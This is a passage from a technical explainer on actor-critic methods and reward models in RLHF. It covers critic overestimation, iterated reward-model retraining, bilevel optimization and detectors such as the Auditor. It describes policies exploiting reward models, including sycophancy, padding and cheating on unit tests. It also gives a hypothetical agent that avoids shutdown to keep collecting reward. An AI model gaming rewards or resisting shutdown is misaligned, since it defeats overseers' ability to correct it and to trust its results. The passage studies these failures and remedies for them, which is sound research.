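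$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta_{\text{critic}}\,\delta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta_{\text{actor}}\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

An actor can learn without a critic by using the total reward of each attempt. Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, note that these totals may vary widely and that such an actor does not use past estimates when its policy changes. A critic can also learn without a separate actor, but good value estimates do not reliably guarantee a near-optimal policy.

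If a critic overrates a situation, the rewards that follow fall short of its prediction, so $\delta$ is negative and the estimate drops. New experience doesn't correct a reward model in this way, because the model's score is itself the reward. If it overrates a response, sampling that response again returns the same high score, and only new human judgements can lower it. A language-model pipeline that uses PPO contains both components, and its critic learns to predict the reward model's scores, including the mistaken ones.

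Errors in the two also have different effects. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that a critic's estimates are resistant to reward hacking because they serve as a baseline and leave the training objective unchanged on average. This is strictly true if the critic supplies only $V(s)$, because subtracting a quantity that doesn't depend on the action doesn't change the average update. In the formula above, however, the critic also supplies $V(s')$, which depends on the action, so errors in $V(s')$ can move the actor in the wrong direction.

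### When a wrong critic gives the right update

A critic can be badly wrong and still produce exactly the right update. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, found a condition that ensures this. If $Q(s,a)$ is the true value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, then the direction that improves the policy fastest is the average of $Q(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ over the policy's own behaviour. A critic is *compatible* with the actor if it has the form

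$$f_w(s,a) = w^\top \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

so that it describes each action only by how the actor's parameters affect that action's probability. Now choose the weights $w$ that minimize the critic's mean squared error on the policy's own behaviour. At the minimum, the remaining errors are uncorrelated with the critic's features:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q - f_w)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}\big[f_w\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[Q\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big].$$

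The critic's errors therefore contribute nothing to the update.

For example, suppose an actor has a single parameter and chooses equally often among three actions, A, B and C. Raising the parameter makes A more likely and C less likely, and at first doesn't change the probability of B. The last column shows a critic that cannot distinguish A from C.

| Action | Effect of the parameter | True value | Compatible critic | Critic that confuses A and C |
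|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Resulting update | | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both critics have a mean squared error of 1.5. The compatible one underrates A and C equally, so the errors cancel and the actor learns to prefer A at the correct rate. With the other critic, the actor learns nothing. As with reward models, the size of the error doesn't determine how much harm it does.

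Sutton and colleagues also prove that a policy improved in this way converges to a point where no small change would help. They assume that the critic finishes fitting after every change to the actor, and that the actor's steps shrink towards zero at a suitable rate. They add in a footnote that a linear critic like the one above may be the only kind that satisfies the compatibility condition.

Large networks rarely meet these requirements. A compatible critic for a 7-billion-parameter policy would need 7 billion weights and features that change whenever the policy does. Engineers instead give the critic its own network and features, and train it for a few steps on each batch. A frozen reward model is even further from meeting the requirements, because it was fitted to responses from an earlier policy and isn't refitted as the policy changes.

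### Letting the critic learn faster

Konda and Tsitsiklis allow both learners to update at every step, as long as the actor changes more and more slowly relative to the critic. If the critic's step size at update $k$ is $k^{-0.6}$ and the actor's is $k^{-0.9}$, the actor's step size is about an eighth of the critic's after 1,000 updates and about a sixtieth after a million. The policy is then almost stationary while the critic evaluates it. Their critic is also linear, and its features must include the compatible ones.

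Under these conditions, the slope of the actor's performance repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero, or within a small margin of zero if the critic relies partly on its own later predictions. A zero slope may mean a mediocre policy that no small change improves. The theorem also requires that every situation remain reachable from every other under any policy, so it doesn't cover irreversible mistakes, which include many of those that worry safety researchers.

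Both theorems take the reward as given. If a reward model supplies it, they guarantee progress on the reward model's score, even for a policy learning to give only the one response among 1,000 that the reward model overrates.

### How the actor exploits the critic's mistakes

Suppose 10 options are all worth 0, and a critic's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but if an actor picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will be too high by about 1.54 on average. With 100 options, the figure is about 2.51. This *overestimation bias* is a case of the optimizer's curse, and it grows with the number of options the actor can search.

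An actor that improves in small steps doesn't pick an outright maximum, so it might seem safe. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, prove that it isn't. Compare two small steps of the same length, one in the direction the critic recommends and one in the direction that is truly best. Call the resulting policies $A$ and $B$, with $\hat Q$ for the critic's estimate and $Q$ for the true value. If the critic doesn't underrate $B$, then

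$$\hat Q(A) \;\ge\; \hat Q(B) \;\ge\; Q(B) \;\ge\; Q(A).$$

The outer inequalities hold because each step is the best one by its own standard. So the critic overrates the policy the actor adopts, unless all the quantities are equal.

The error can then spread, because a critic learns partly from its own estimates of later situations. If each update adds 0.1 to an estimate's error and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, the errors add up to an overestimate of $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$. If the critic overrates a bad action, the actor learns to take it more often.

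Fujimoto and colleagues checked this on simulated robots that learn to hop and walk. They compared the value estimates of a standard algorithm's critic with the average return over 1,000 episodes and found that the critic clearly overestimated returns. They also varied how quickly the critic's learning targets followed its latest estimates. With a fixed policy, the estimates settled to similar levels at every speed, but when the policy learned from the estimates, fast-moving targets made them diverge wildly. Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar effect of optimization in reward models of nearly equal accuracy, whose scores diverged from one another only after optimization.

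### Twin critics

TD3, the remedy Fujimoto and colleagues propose, trains two critics. The actor optimizes against one, but the learning target for both is the lower of their two estimates. The second critic had no part in choosing the action, so its errors should be less likely to favour that action. In the example with 10 options, the average bias falls from +1.54 to about −0.05 if the critics' errors are independent, but stays at +1.54 if their errors are identical. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their critics aren't fully independent, since both learn from the same stored experience and the same targets.

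TD3 also updates the actor once for every two critic updates, roughly like the slower actor in Konda and Tsitsiklis's theorem. It adds a little noise to the actions used in the targets. The table gives average returns over 10 runs for each of four simulated robots.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the lower-of-two rule | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
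| Without the slower actor | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Without the noise | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |

Taking the lower of the two critics' estimates mattered most on three of the robots and slightly reduced the return on the fourth. Slowing the actor helped less consistently, but Fujimoto and colleagues slowed it only by a factor of two, which is a mild test of the idea. They didn't slow it further because the actor would have had too few updates to learn from.

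Taking the lower of two independent estimates gives a value that is on average 0.56 too low if the actor has not selected the action for its high score. *Mitigating Estimation Errors by Twin TD-Regularized Actor and Critic* (2023) reports that the rule does cause underestimation, usually early in training or when the reward signal is corrupted. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this much better than overestimation, because an actor avoids the actions its critic underrates and so doesn't spread the error. Underrated responses did little harm in the 1,000-response example for the same reason.

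### When no new experience arrives

A learner that can act can also correct overestimates by trying the options it overrates. When such an option yields an average reward of 0, the learner lowers its estimate and moves on to the next, until it has tested every option that looked good. It may never retry options it underrates, but it can't keep choosing an option while still greatly overrating it.

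*Offline reinforcement learning* removes this defence. The learner gets a fixed dataset of past behaviour, such as hospital records, and has to produce a policy without trying any actions itself. The critic must still estimate the value of actions that rarely or never appear in the data. Fitting the critic to the data doesn't limit its errors on those actions, and training pushes the actor toward the ones the critic overrates. In the example with 10 options, an offline learner chooses an option with an estimated value of about 1.54 and a true value of 0, and nothing in later training reveals the mistake.

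This is the closest parallel to optimizing a policy against a frozen reward model. The policy produces new responses, but training collects no new evidence about their true reward. The remedies are also similar. Offline methods typically either keep the policy close to the behaviour in the data, as a KL penalty does, or lower the estimates for actions the data don't support. The coverage bound explains why both can help.

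Reward models resemble offline critics but differ in two ways. Offline datasets usually record real rewards, while a reward model learns only from people's comparisons. On the other hand, offline critics build estimates on other estimates, so an error of 0.1 per step can grow to 10. A reward model that scores one complete response has no later steps where errors could accumulate. Conversations and agent tasks with many separately scored steps would reintroduce some of that risk.

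### One network or two

An actor and a critic can share most of a network, with separate small output layers. Each can then use features the other has learned, but training one can disturb the other. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method meant to keep the benefit without the interference. The method alternates between training separate actor and critic networks and training the actor's network to predict value, with a KL penalty to keep the actor's behaviour the same. In nearly all of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, it learned from substantially less play than a carefully tuned PPO baseline.

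The two learners also needed different amounts of training. One pass over each batch was nearly best for the actor, while the value predictions kept improving with repeated passes, up to about six. A conventional shared network has to use the same number of passes for both. Interrupting the actor's usual training too often to train it to predict value hurt performance.

A variant with a single network did almost as well. In it, the critic's training could change the shared layers only during the pauses. Most of the benefit therefore came from separating the updates rather than from using separate networks.

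Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, examined what the actor and critic each learn on the same games. With PPO, separate networks outperformed a shared network that had four times as many parameters. The separate actor's features held 20% less information about which training level was being played than the shared network's features did, and the separate critic's held 35% more. The paper gives the example of an inspector on an assembly line. Acting well only requires knowing whether the current part is defective, but predicting future reward also requires knowing how many parts are left, which helps identify the level. An actor that picks up this information may memorize levels instead of learning to inspect parts.

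Cobbe and colleagues call sharing critical in these games, but Garcin and colleagues got better results from PPO without it. Garcin's group suggests that value information helps an actor when it comes from large, varied batches, as it does in the 2020 method.

The actor and critic influenced each other even when they were separate networks. When Garcin and colleagues gave the critic an extra training objective, the actor began collecting experience that contained more of the information needed for that objective. This usually made performance worse. The critic had no direct access to the actor's parameters, but its estimates guided the actor's updates and so determined what data both learned from. Neither study involved a reward model, but the result gives reason to doubt that separating the parameters of two linked learners makes them independent.

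### Removing the critic from language-model training

In language-model training, the critic takes a lot of compute and often predicts poorly. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that it is typically as large as the policy. To test whether larger critics predict better, Shan and colleagues held an 8-billion-parameter policy fixed and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its chance of solving mathematics problems from partial solutions. The critics' error was about the same at every size but varied sharply between training runs that differed only in random seed.

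Many developers have therefore dropped the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards with one another. The advantage of response $i$, which multiplies its update, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline instead of the critic's prediction, but it still needs a source for the rewards $r_i$. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a reward model that scores the responses. On checkable tasks, a program can score them instead. GRPO therefore removes the critic, which experience corrects, but keeps any reward model, which only human judgement corrects.

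Dividing by the standard deviation can make a reward model's small errors more influential. Four responses with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four responses with scores of 7.00, 7.01, 7.02 and 7.03 get the same advantages, though those differences may be noise. The division may speed up learning from the closely spaced scores that slowed training in Razin and colleagues' experiments, but it amplifies small errors as much as small real differences.

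A single advantage for the whole response also gives every word equal credit. If a proof has nine correct steps and a wrong tenth, GRPO makes all ten less likely. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes evidence suggesting that group baselines generally can't replace a critic in standard reinforcement learning. It also observes that PPO and even simpler methods work unexpectedly well on language models, so GRPO's baseline can't fully explain recent progress.

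Shan and colleagues propose improving the critic rather than removing it. Their critic is a language model that writes out its reasoning before rating the chance of success from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because a stronger policy is more likely to complete the same half-finished proof. Without enough information about the policy, even GPT-5 predicted success poorly. On six mathematics benchmarks, performance kept improving with the new critic after it had levelled off with the alternatives. A reward model, by contrast, shouldn't need information about which policy wrote a response, since that doesn't change how good the response is.

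### Mistaking value for reward

Reward and value are separate quantities in an actor-critic system, but people's choices can reflect both. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them but expect them to improve her health. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that confusing reward with value in a reward model can lead to the worst possible policy.

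Their example has three situations. In the common one, the agent receives a reward of 0 at each step, and each attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. It then reaches a stepping stone, where the reward is −1 per step and it can stay or continue to the goal. The goal gives a large reward $M$ and returns the agent to the start. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Staying on the stepping stone forever earns −1 per step, the lowest average of any policy.

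The stepping stone has a low reward but a high value, because the goal comes next. Measured from the common situation, its value is about 97 and the goal's is about 99. Suppose the learned reward is a mixture,

$$\hat r = (1-\kappa)\,r + \kappa\,V.$$

Once $\kappa$ exceeds about 2%, the stepping stone's learned reward is high enough that staying there scores better than completing the cycle. An agent that optimizes $\hat r$ perfectly then never reaches the goal again.

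Ordinary reward learning can produce far more confusion than that. The standard method assumes that people comparing two clips of behaviour prefer the one with more reward in it, but people also tend to prefer a clip that ends closer to the goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge this way and compare only single steps from the same starting point, the learned reward converges to the value function plus a constant as the number of comparisons grows without limit. More data of this kind therefore can't remove the confusion. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

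Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 Atari experiment in which something similar happened. An agent trained on a learned reward had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it stopped at the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that gets reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient would bring no further reward, so the therapist keeps prompting one-minute successes. Similarly, if people want an agent to shut down and the reward model rewards steps towards shutdown, the agent may stay on to repeat those steps.

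The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-situation example, and Marklund and colleagues say that their exact definition of a mixture is probably too strict for real systems. The failure also requires that the system can return to the stepping stone repeatedly. A chatbot that receives one score for a complete response can't do this, but an agent that receives rewards throughout a long task might be able to.

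A critic that overrates the top of a ladder gets corrected when the predicted reward doesn't arrive. But if the reward model makes the same mistake, the reward arrives at every step and confirms the critic's estimate. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a way to separate reward from value. The method assumes that people judge a clip by the reward in it plus the value of the situation where it ends, and it learns both functions from their choices. Comparisons of single steps from the same starting point reveal only the values, so separating the reward requires longer clips or knowledge of which situations lead to which.

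## Does retraining the reward model alongside the policy restore the guarantees?

A critic keeps learning while its actor trains, and early work on RLHF treated the reward model the same way. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. During training, people kept comparing clips of the agents' behaviour, and the reward model kept learning from all the comparisons so far. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, which had no ready-made reward function, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

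To test whether timing mattered, Christiano and colleagues also trained agents on comparisons gathered only at the beginning. They used the same number of comparisons as before (700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each game), labelled automatically from the true reward. These agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies that repeated the same shots. An untrained agent loses nearly every point, so the reward model probably learned far more about losing than about winning from the early clips.

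### How fresh labels repair coverage

In the earlier example with 1,000 responses, people labelling the reference policy's output would rarely see the overrated response, but the policy optimized at $\beta=0.1$ produces it 98% of the time. Ten samples from the optimized policy are almost certain to include it. Once people label it worthless and the reward model learns the correction, the next policy has a true reward above 0.999.

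Fixing several faults in a reward model can take several rounds of retraining. Suppose the reward model gives scores of 4, 3 and 2 to three worthless responses. At $\beta=0.1$, the policy gives the first about 22,000 times as often as the second, so the first round of labels exposes only one fault. After that fault is corrected, the policy shifts to the response scored 3. If the reward model then trains only on the newest comparisons, it may lose the first correction, and the policy can return to the response originally scored 4. Keeping the old comparisons in the training data prevents this cycle.

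The coverage bound gives the same advice. Suppose that after $K$ rounds the data contain equal shares of responses from policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$, and call the mixture $\nu$. Each policy supplies a $1/K$ share of $\nu$, so $\pi_k/\nu$ never exceeds $K$, and

$$1+\chi^2(\pi_k\,\|\,\nu) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\!\left[\frac{\pi_k}{\nu}\right] \;\le\; K.$$

After four rounds, the coverage factor is at most 4 for every policy whose responses people have labelled.

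But the bound doesn't cover the next round's policy. If that policy moves far from all the earlier ones, its coverage factor can be huge again. If each round at most doubles the probability of any response, the next policy's factor is at most $2K$. Fresh labels therefore protect best when the policy changes little between rounds of labeling, just as actor-critic training is more stable when the actor changes slowly.

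### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated retraining in a small simulation. A 7-billion-parameter gold model took the place of human annotators. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts, the gold model labelled pairs of answers, a new reward model learned from the labels, and PPO optimized a policy against it.

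Retraining the reward model helped considerably. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergences, with every method of combining the data. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. By the fourth round, however, that reward model had four times as much data, so the result doesn't clearly show that old comparisons matter for coverage. A version that kept the amount constant by sampling from every round did only slightly better than one using the newest comparisons alone. The amount of data therefore seems to explain much of the advantage, at least over four rounds.

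Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging either their scores or their parameters. Neither method did much better than using the newest model. With 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score nearly matched training on all the data.

The results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was safest. When the researchers continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth. They attribute this to the policy's responses becoming less varied, since a corrected reward model can reinforce good responses only if the policy still produces some. Starting partway between the original model and the latest policy worked better, but the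 runs that had overoptimized most severely still didn't recover.

Retraining can correct the reward model while the policy keeps the bad behavior it learned from the earlier version. Restarting the policy avoids this problem but also discards useful learning. The experiment assumes that the annotator's standards never change and that the policy can't influence the annotator, though it can influence real people.

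### Two nested optimizations

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, argue that the usual alternation between fitting a reward model and training a policy solves the wrong problem. When the reward model learns, it treats the comparisons as given. But those comparisons come from a policy that was optimized for the reward model, so a change to the reward model will also change which comparisons people see next. With $\phi$ for the reward model's parameters, $\theta$ for the policy's and $\ell$ for the loss on a comparison, they write the problem as

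$$\min_{\phi}\; F\big(\phi,\theta^*(\phi)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim \pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}}\big[\ell(\phi;y_1,y_2)\big], \qquad \theta^*(\phi)=\arg\max_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(y)\big].$$

This is a *bilevel* problem, meaning that one optimization contains another. The effect of changing $\phi$ has two parts:

$$\frac{dF}{d\phi} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \phi} + \left(\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}.$$

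Alternating updates to the reward model and the policy improve the reward model's fit to the current comparisons, but they don't account for how the policy will respond or what comparisons its response will produce.

Calculating that part exactly requires inverting the matrix of second derivatives of the policy's objective. For a policy with 7 billion parameters, this matrix has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. Chakraborty and colleagues tested their algorithm on much smaller networks, which learned to make a simulated robot walk, open a door or press a button. Simulated teachers, designed to make some human-like mistakes, compared the robot's movements. The algorithm needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing alternating methods. In one example, a robot trained by an alternating method got stuck in front of the door, while a robot trained by their algorithm opened it.

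They also prove that the average squared gradient of $F$ shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ over $T$ updates. Like the actor-critic theorems, this promises only a point that no small change would improve. The proof assumes that the policy has a single best setting for each reward function and that the algorithm can obtain exact derivatives. It also relies on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which in its usual form requires that, for some constant $\mu>0$,

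$$\|\nabla_\theta V(\theta)\|^2 \;\ge\; 2\mu\,\big(V^*-V(\theta)\big),$$

where $V(\theta)$ is the policy's expected reward and $V^*$ the highest possible. Under this condition, a policy can't get stuck at a mediocre point, because the gradient vanishes only at the best one.

*Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) constructs a smooth policy that gives every action a positive probability but still gets stuck, so the PL condition can fail even in well-behaved cases. More general results on bilevel optimization don't solve this problem. According to *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026), most of them assume that the inner problem is convex, which policy optimization is not. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026)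 states that most analyses don't extend to policies that must also satisfy constraints.

Gaur and colleagues avoid assuming the PL condition everywhere by using a KL penalty strong enough to keep the policy near the reference policy, where they prove that the objective is well shaped. Their method trains a second copy of the policy under a slightly altered objective and uses the difference between the copies to estimate what would otherwise require inverting a huge matrix. The reward model, policy and critic all learn together. The number of samples needed to bring the squared gradient down to about $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^3$ in earlier work, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes about four times as many samples instead of eight. But the guarantee applies close to the reference policy, where overoptimization is usually mildest.

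The theorem holds even if people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Convergence is therefore no evidence that the reward model has learned what people want.

The bilevel objective can even make a correct reward model worse. Suppose a prompt has two responses, equally likely under the reference policy. Response A leads B by 2 points in true reward, so people choose it 88% of the time, and the policy optimizes the learned reward at $\beta=1$. Alternating updates settle on the correct lead of 2, because that lead best predicts people's choices for any mix of pairs. The full bilevel loss, however, is lowest at a lead of about 1.1.

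This happens because the policy sometimes gives the same response twice, and no reward model can predict which of two identical answers a person will pick. Shrinking the lead makes the policy give B more often, which produces more pairs of different responses, and those are easy to predict. The loss falls, but the policy now gives the better response 75% of the time instead of 88%. Adding the part that alternating updates omit is therefore not always worthwhile. It may still help when the reward model can't fit people's choices everywhere, as is likely in the robot tasks. The framework of Chakraborty and colleagues also allows other outer objectives, including a direct measure of the policy's quality if designers have one.

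### Corrections from a rule

Human labels are slow to collect, but on some tasks a program can supply corrections. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses one for mathematics problems with known answers. The program extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the reference answer. On a benchmark, its approvals were reliable, with 345 of the 360 accepted solutions correct. Its rejections were unreliable and included 204 correct solutions, often because the program couldn't parse the answer's format.

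Cooper's design accounts for this difference. At each training step, the policy generates 16 solutions to each problem. A reward model scores them against the reference answer, and GRPO updates the policy. The algorithm then picks one solution that the program accepts and has a language model rewrite it to reach a wrong answer. The program checks that the new answer doesn't match the reference. The reward model trains to score the original above the altered version, skipping any problem without a usable pair.

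The researchers compared Cooper with training that kept the same reward model fixed and with training that used the program's verdict directly as the reward. The averages below cover five sets of mathematics problems, including MATH500.

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, average | Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | Llama-3.2-1B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.63% | 54.57% | 29.58% | 38.50% |
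| Fixed reward model | 29.70% | 29.17% | 20.70% | 24.80% |
| Program alone | 57.55% | 57.48% | 34.20% | 42.19% |
| Cooper | 58.05% | 58.02% | 34.88% | 42.69% |

These averages follow from the five published scores. The paper itself prints 38.91% for the fixed reward model with Qwen, which doesn't match them.

With the fixed reward model, the Qwen policy's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120 and kept falling, while its training reward jumped to nearly 1, the maximum. With Cooper, the training reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy rose. Updating the reward model prevented the collapse, but using the program alone also prevented it, and Cooper improved on the program by only about half a percentage point.

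The reward model's accuracy on a separate benchmark would not have predicted these results. The fixed model scored 89.42%, and the one that kept learning stayed around 89.7%. The updates presumably corrected the reward model's scores for the particular responses the policy was learning to exploit, few of which were in the benchmark.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on being able to check answers. If a program can check answers reliably, developers can often use it as the reward, so co-training can help most on tasks where a program can confirm some good responses but misses many others.

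### A detector trained on exploits

Another approach corrects the reward without changing the reward model. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) freezes the reward model and trains a separate detector, the Auditor. A language model called the Hacker learns to write responses that score highly and evade the Auditor. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and learns to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from good responses. Ordinary RLHF follows, with each score reduced according to how likely the Auditor rates the response to be an exploit.

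People don't have to label the exploits. The Auditor's good examples are responses that people preferred in the original data, confirmed by measures specific to each task. Its bad examples are Hacker responses that score above the preferred response but whose internal representations in the reward model differ unusually from those of the rejected response. The outside information comes mostly from old human comparisons, combined with a search for places where the reward model extrapolates badly from them. The Auditor's training also keeps old exploits that it still fails to detect, for the same reason that a reward model's training should keep old comparisons.

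The method reduced sycophancy, padding and cheating on unit tests in models from three families. With one Llama model, ordinary training led to cheating in more than half of cases. Retraining the reward model once on the Hacker's exploits lowered this to about a third, and using the Auditor lowered it to less than a fifth.

Beigi and colleagues attribute the gap to retraining the reward model being a one-time fix, while the Auditor checks responses throughout training. But the Auditor is also frozen by then, so continual learning can't be the reason. A likelier explanation is that the Auditor uses more than the final score. Among the highest-scoring responses, good answers and exploits received similar scores but had clearly different internal activations.

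The Auditor may not catch mistakes in the original human comparisons. If annotators preferred flattery, a flattering response will look like one of the good examples. The researchers acknowledge this limit and suggest that such failures may need other remedies.

### Adaptation without new labels

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, January 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model at every step without new labels. R2M builds on the observation that a policy's hidden states, the internal activations it computes while processing a response, contain information about which responses people prefer. It passes these states to the reward model, which combines them with its own representation of the text to score the response.

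After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and trains the reward model on that pair, treating the higher-scoring response as preferred. An additional loss term widens the differences between scores. The updates take little compute because R2M trains only the final scoring layer and the part that reads the hidden states, and freezes the rest of the reward model.

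The table shows results with GRPO. The dialogue policy was Llama-3-8B, and its win rates are adjusted for response length. The summarization policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter model.

| Reward model | Dialogue win rate | Summarization win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 29.5% | 75.2% |
| Fixed, after extra training on labelled comparisons | 31.5% | 66.3% |
| Scoring layer retrained on the model's own scores | 32.0% | 67.0% |
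| Reads hidden states but doesn't learn | 25.6% | 51.1% |
| R2M | 35.6% | 81.0% |

R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. In a related dialogue experiment, replacing the hidden states with random noise gave worse results than leaving the reward model fixed, so the states seem to carry useful information.

Retraining only the scoring layer is the closest to adapting the reward model without new information. It improved performance slightly on dialogue, but performance on summarization fell by 8.2 points. Self-labelling may not have caused that drop, because the reward model with extra labelled training did just as badly on summarization.

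R2M's reward model scores a response using the policy's internal state as well as the text, so two policies could write identical answers and receive different rewards. Someone investigating a bad response can no longer determine its score from the text alone.

### Can both models go wrong together?

R2M's results show that adaptation without new labels can help, but not that it is enough. Let $\phi_0$ and $\theta_0$ be the parameters of the reward model and the policy when training begins, and $\phi_T$ and $\theta_T$ their parameters after $T$ steps. If every update depends only on the two models, a fixed set of prompts and random chance, then the data-processing inequality from information theory gives

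$$I(r^*;\,\phi_T,\theta_T) \;\le\; I(r^*;\,\phi_0,\theta_0).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. Training can't increase the information the two models together contain about the true reward.

Two groups of users could give identical answers in the original comparisons but disagree about a kind of response that the comparisons never included. Starting from the same models, training would proceed identically for both groups, and the resulting policy would be wrong for at least one of them. A single new comparison involving that kind of response could distinguish the groups.

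This is consistent with R2M's improvement. The policy and the reward model learned from different data, so the policy's hidden states can contain information that the reward model lacked. R2M makes better use of the information already in the two models, but it cannot detect an error that both models share.

Training a reward model on its own rankings can also make it more confident without new evidence. Suppose the model scores a worse response 0.1 points above a better one, so it predicts a 52% chance that people will choose the worse response. R2M's rule would label the worse response as preferred. If each update adjusts the two scores directly with a step size of 0.1, the lead grows to 2 points after about 40 updates, and the predicted chance rises to 88%. The policy produces the worse response more and more often, so more of the reward model's training pairs rank that response first.

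Real updates affect many responses at once, so other comparisons might reverse the mistake. When most of the initial rankings are right, self-training can spread correct patterns to uncertain cases. But there is little reason to trust the initial rankings in regions the original data didn't cover.

The methods that use outside information are less exposed to joint drift. In Cooper, a faulty reward model may rank a wrong solution first, but the program chooses the example the reward model learns from. People made that choice in the 2017 experiments. The correction is still only as reliable as its source, and a policy that learns to mislead annotators can make their judgements drift too.

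### Measuring progress when the reward moves

When the reward model changes during training, a rising score may mean that the policy has improved or that the reward model now gives higher scores to the same outputs. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so two versions of a reward model can agree on every comparison and still give very different averages. Christiano and colleagues normalized their rewards to average zero, which helped the agent learn but meant that the average couldn't be used to track improvement.

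*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, and the 2017 paper both warn that a changing reward also makes the policy's task harder. The 2017 researchers chose policy-gradient methods because they cope better with changing rewards. They also adjusted one of these methods to explore more, since an agent that has stopped trying new behaviour may miss a change in the reward. In the Atari games, they trained the reward model before the agent started learning, to reduce the risk of the agent getting stuck in bad behaviour learned from an untrained reward model.

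Huang, Xia and colleagues show that the policy's reward climbed higher with R2M than with the fixed reward model. This is weak evidence of better responses, because R2M's loss is designed to widen the gaps between scores, and the researchers suspect that this raises the rewards. The win rates in dialogue and summarization are more informative, since something other than the reward model judged the responses.

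Wolf and colleagues put reward models on a common scale, then compared their whole distributions of scores. They found disagreements with the gold model that average scores had hidden, and these grew again at high KL divergences in every round. They could make this comparison because the gold model never changed. Outside a simulation, developers need people to judge the current policy's responses under the same instructions each round, and have to keep some of those judgements out of training.

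## Does making one model both policy and reward model restore them?

Retraining the reward model alongside the policy still leaves two models that can diverge. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains only one model. It fits a policy directly to people's comparisons, and the policy's own probabilities serve as the reward model. In other merged designs, the same network writes both the response and a judgement of it.

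### Reading a reward off a policy

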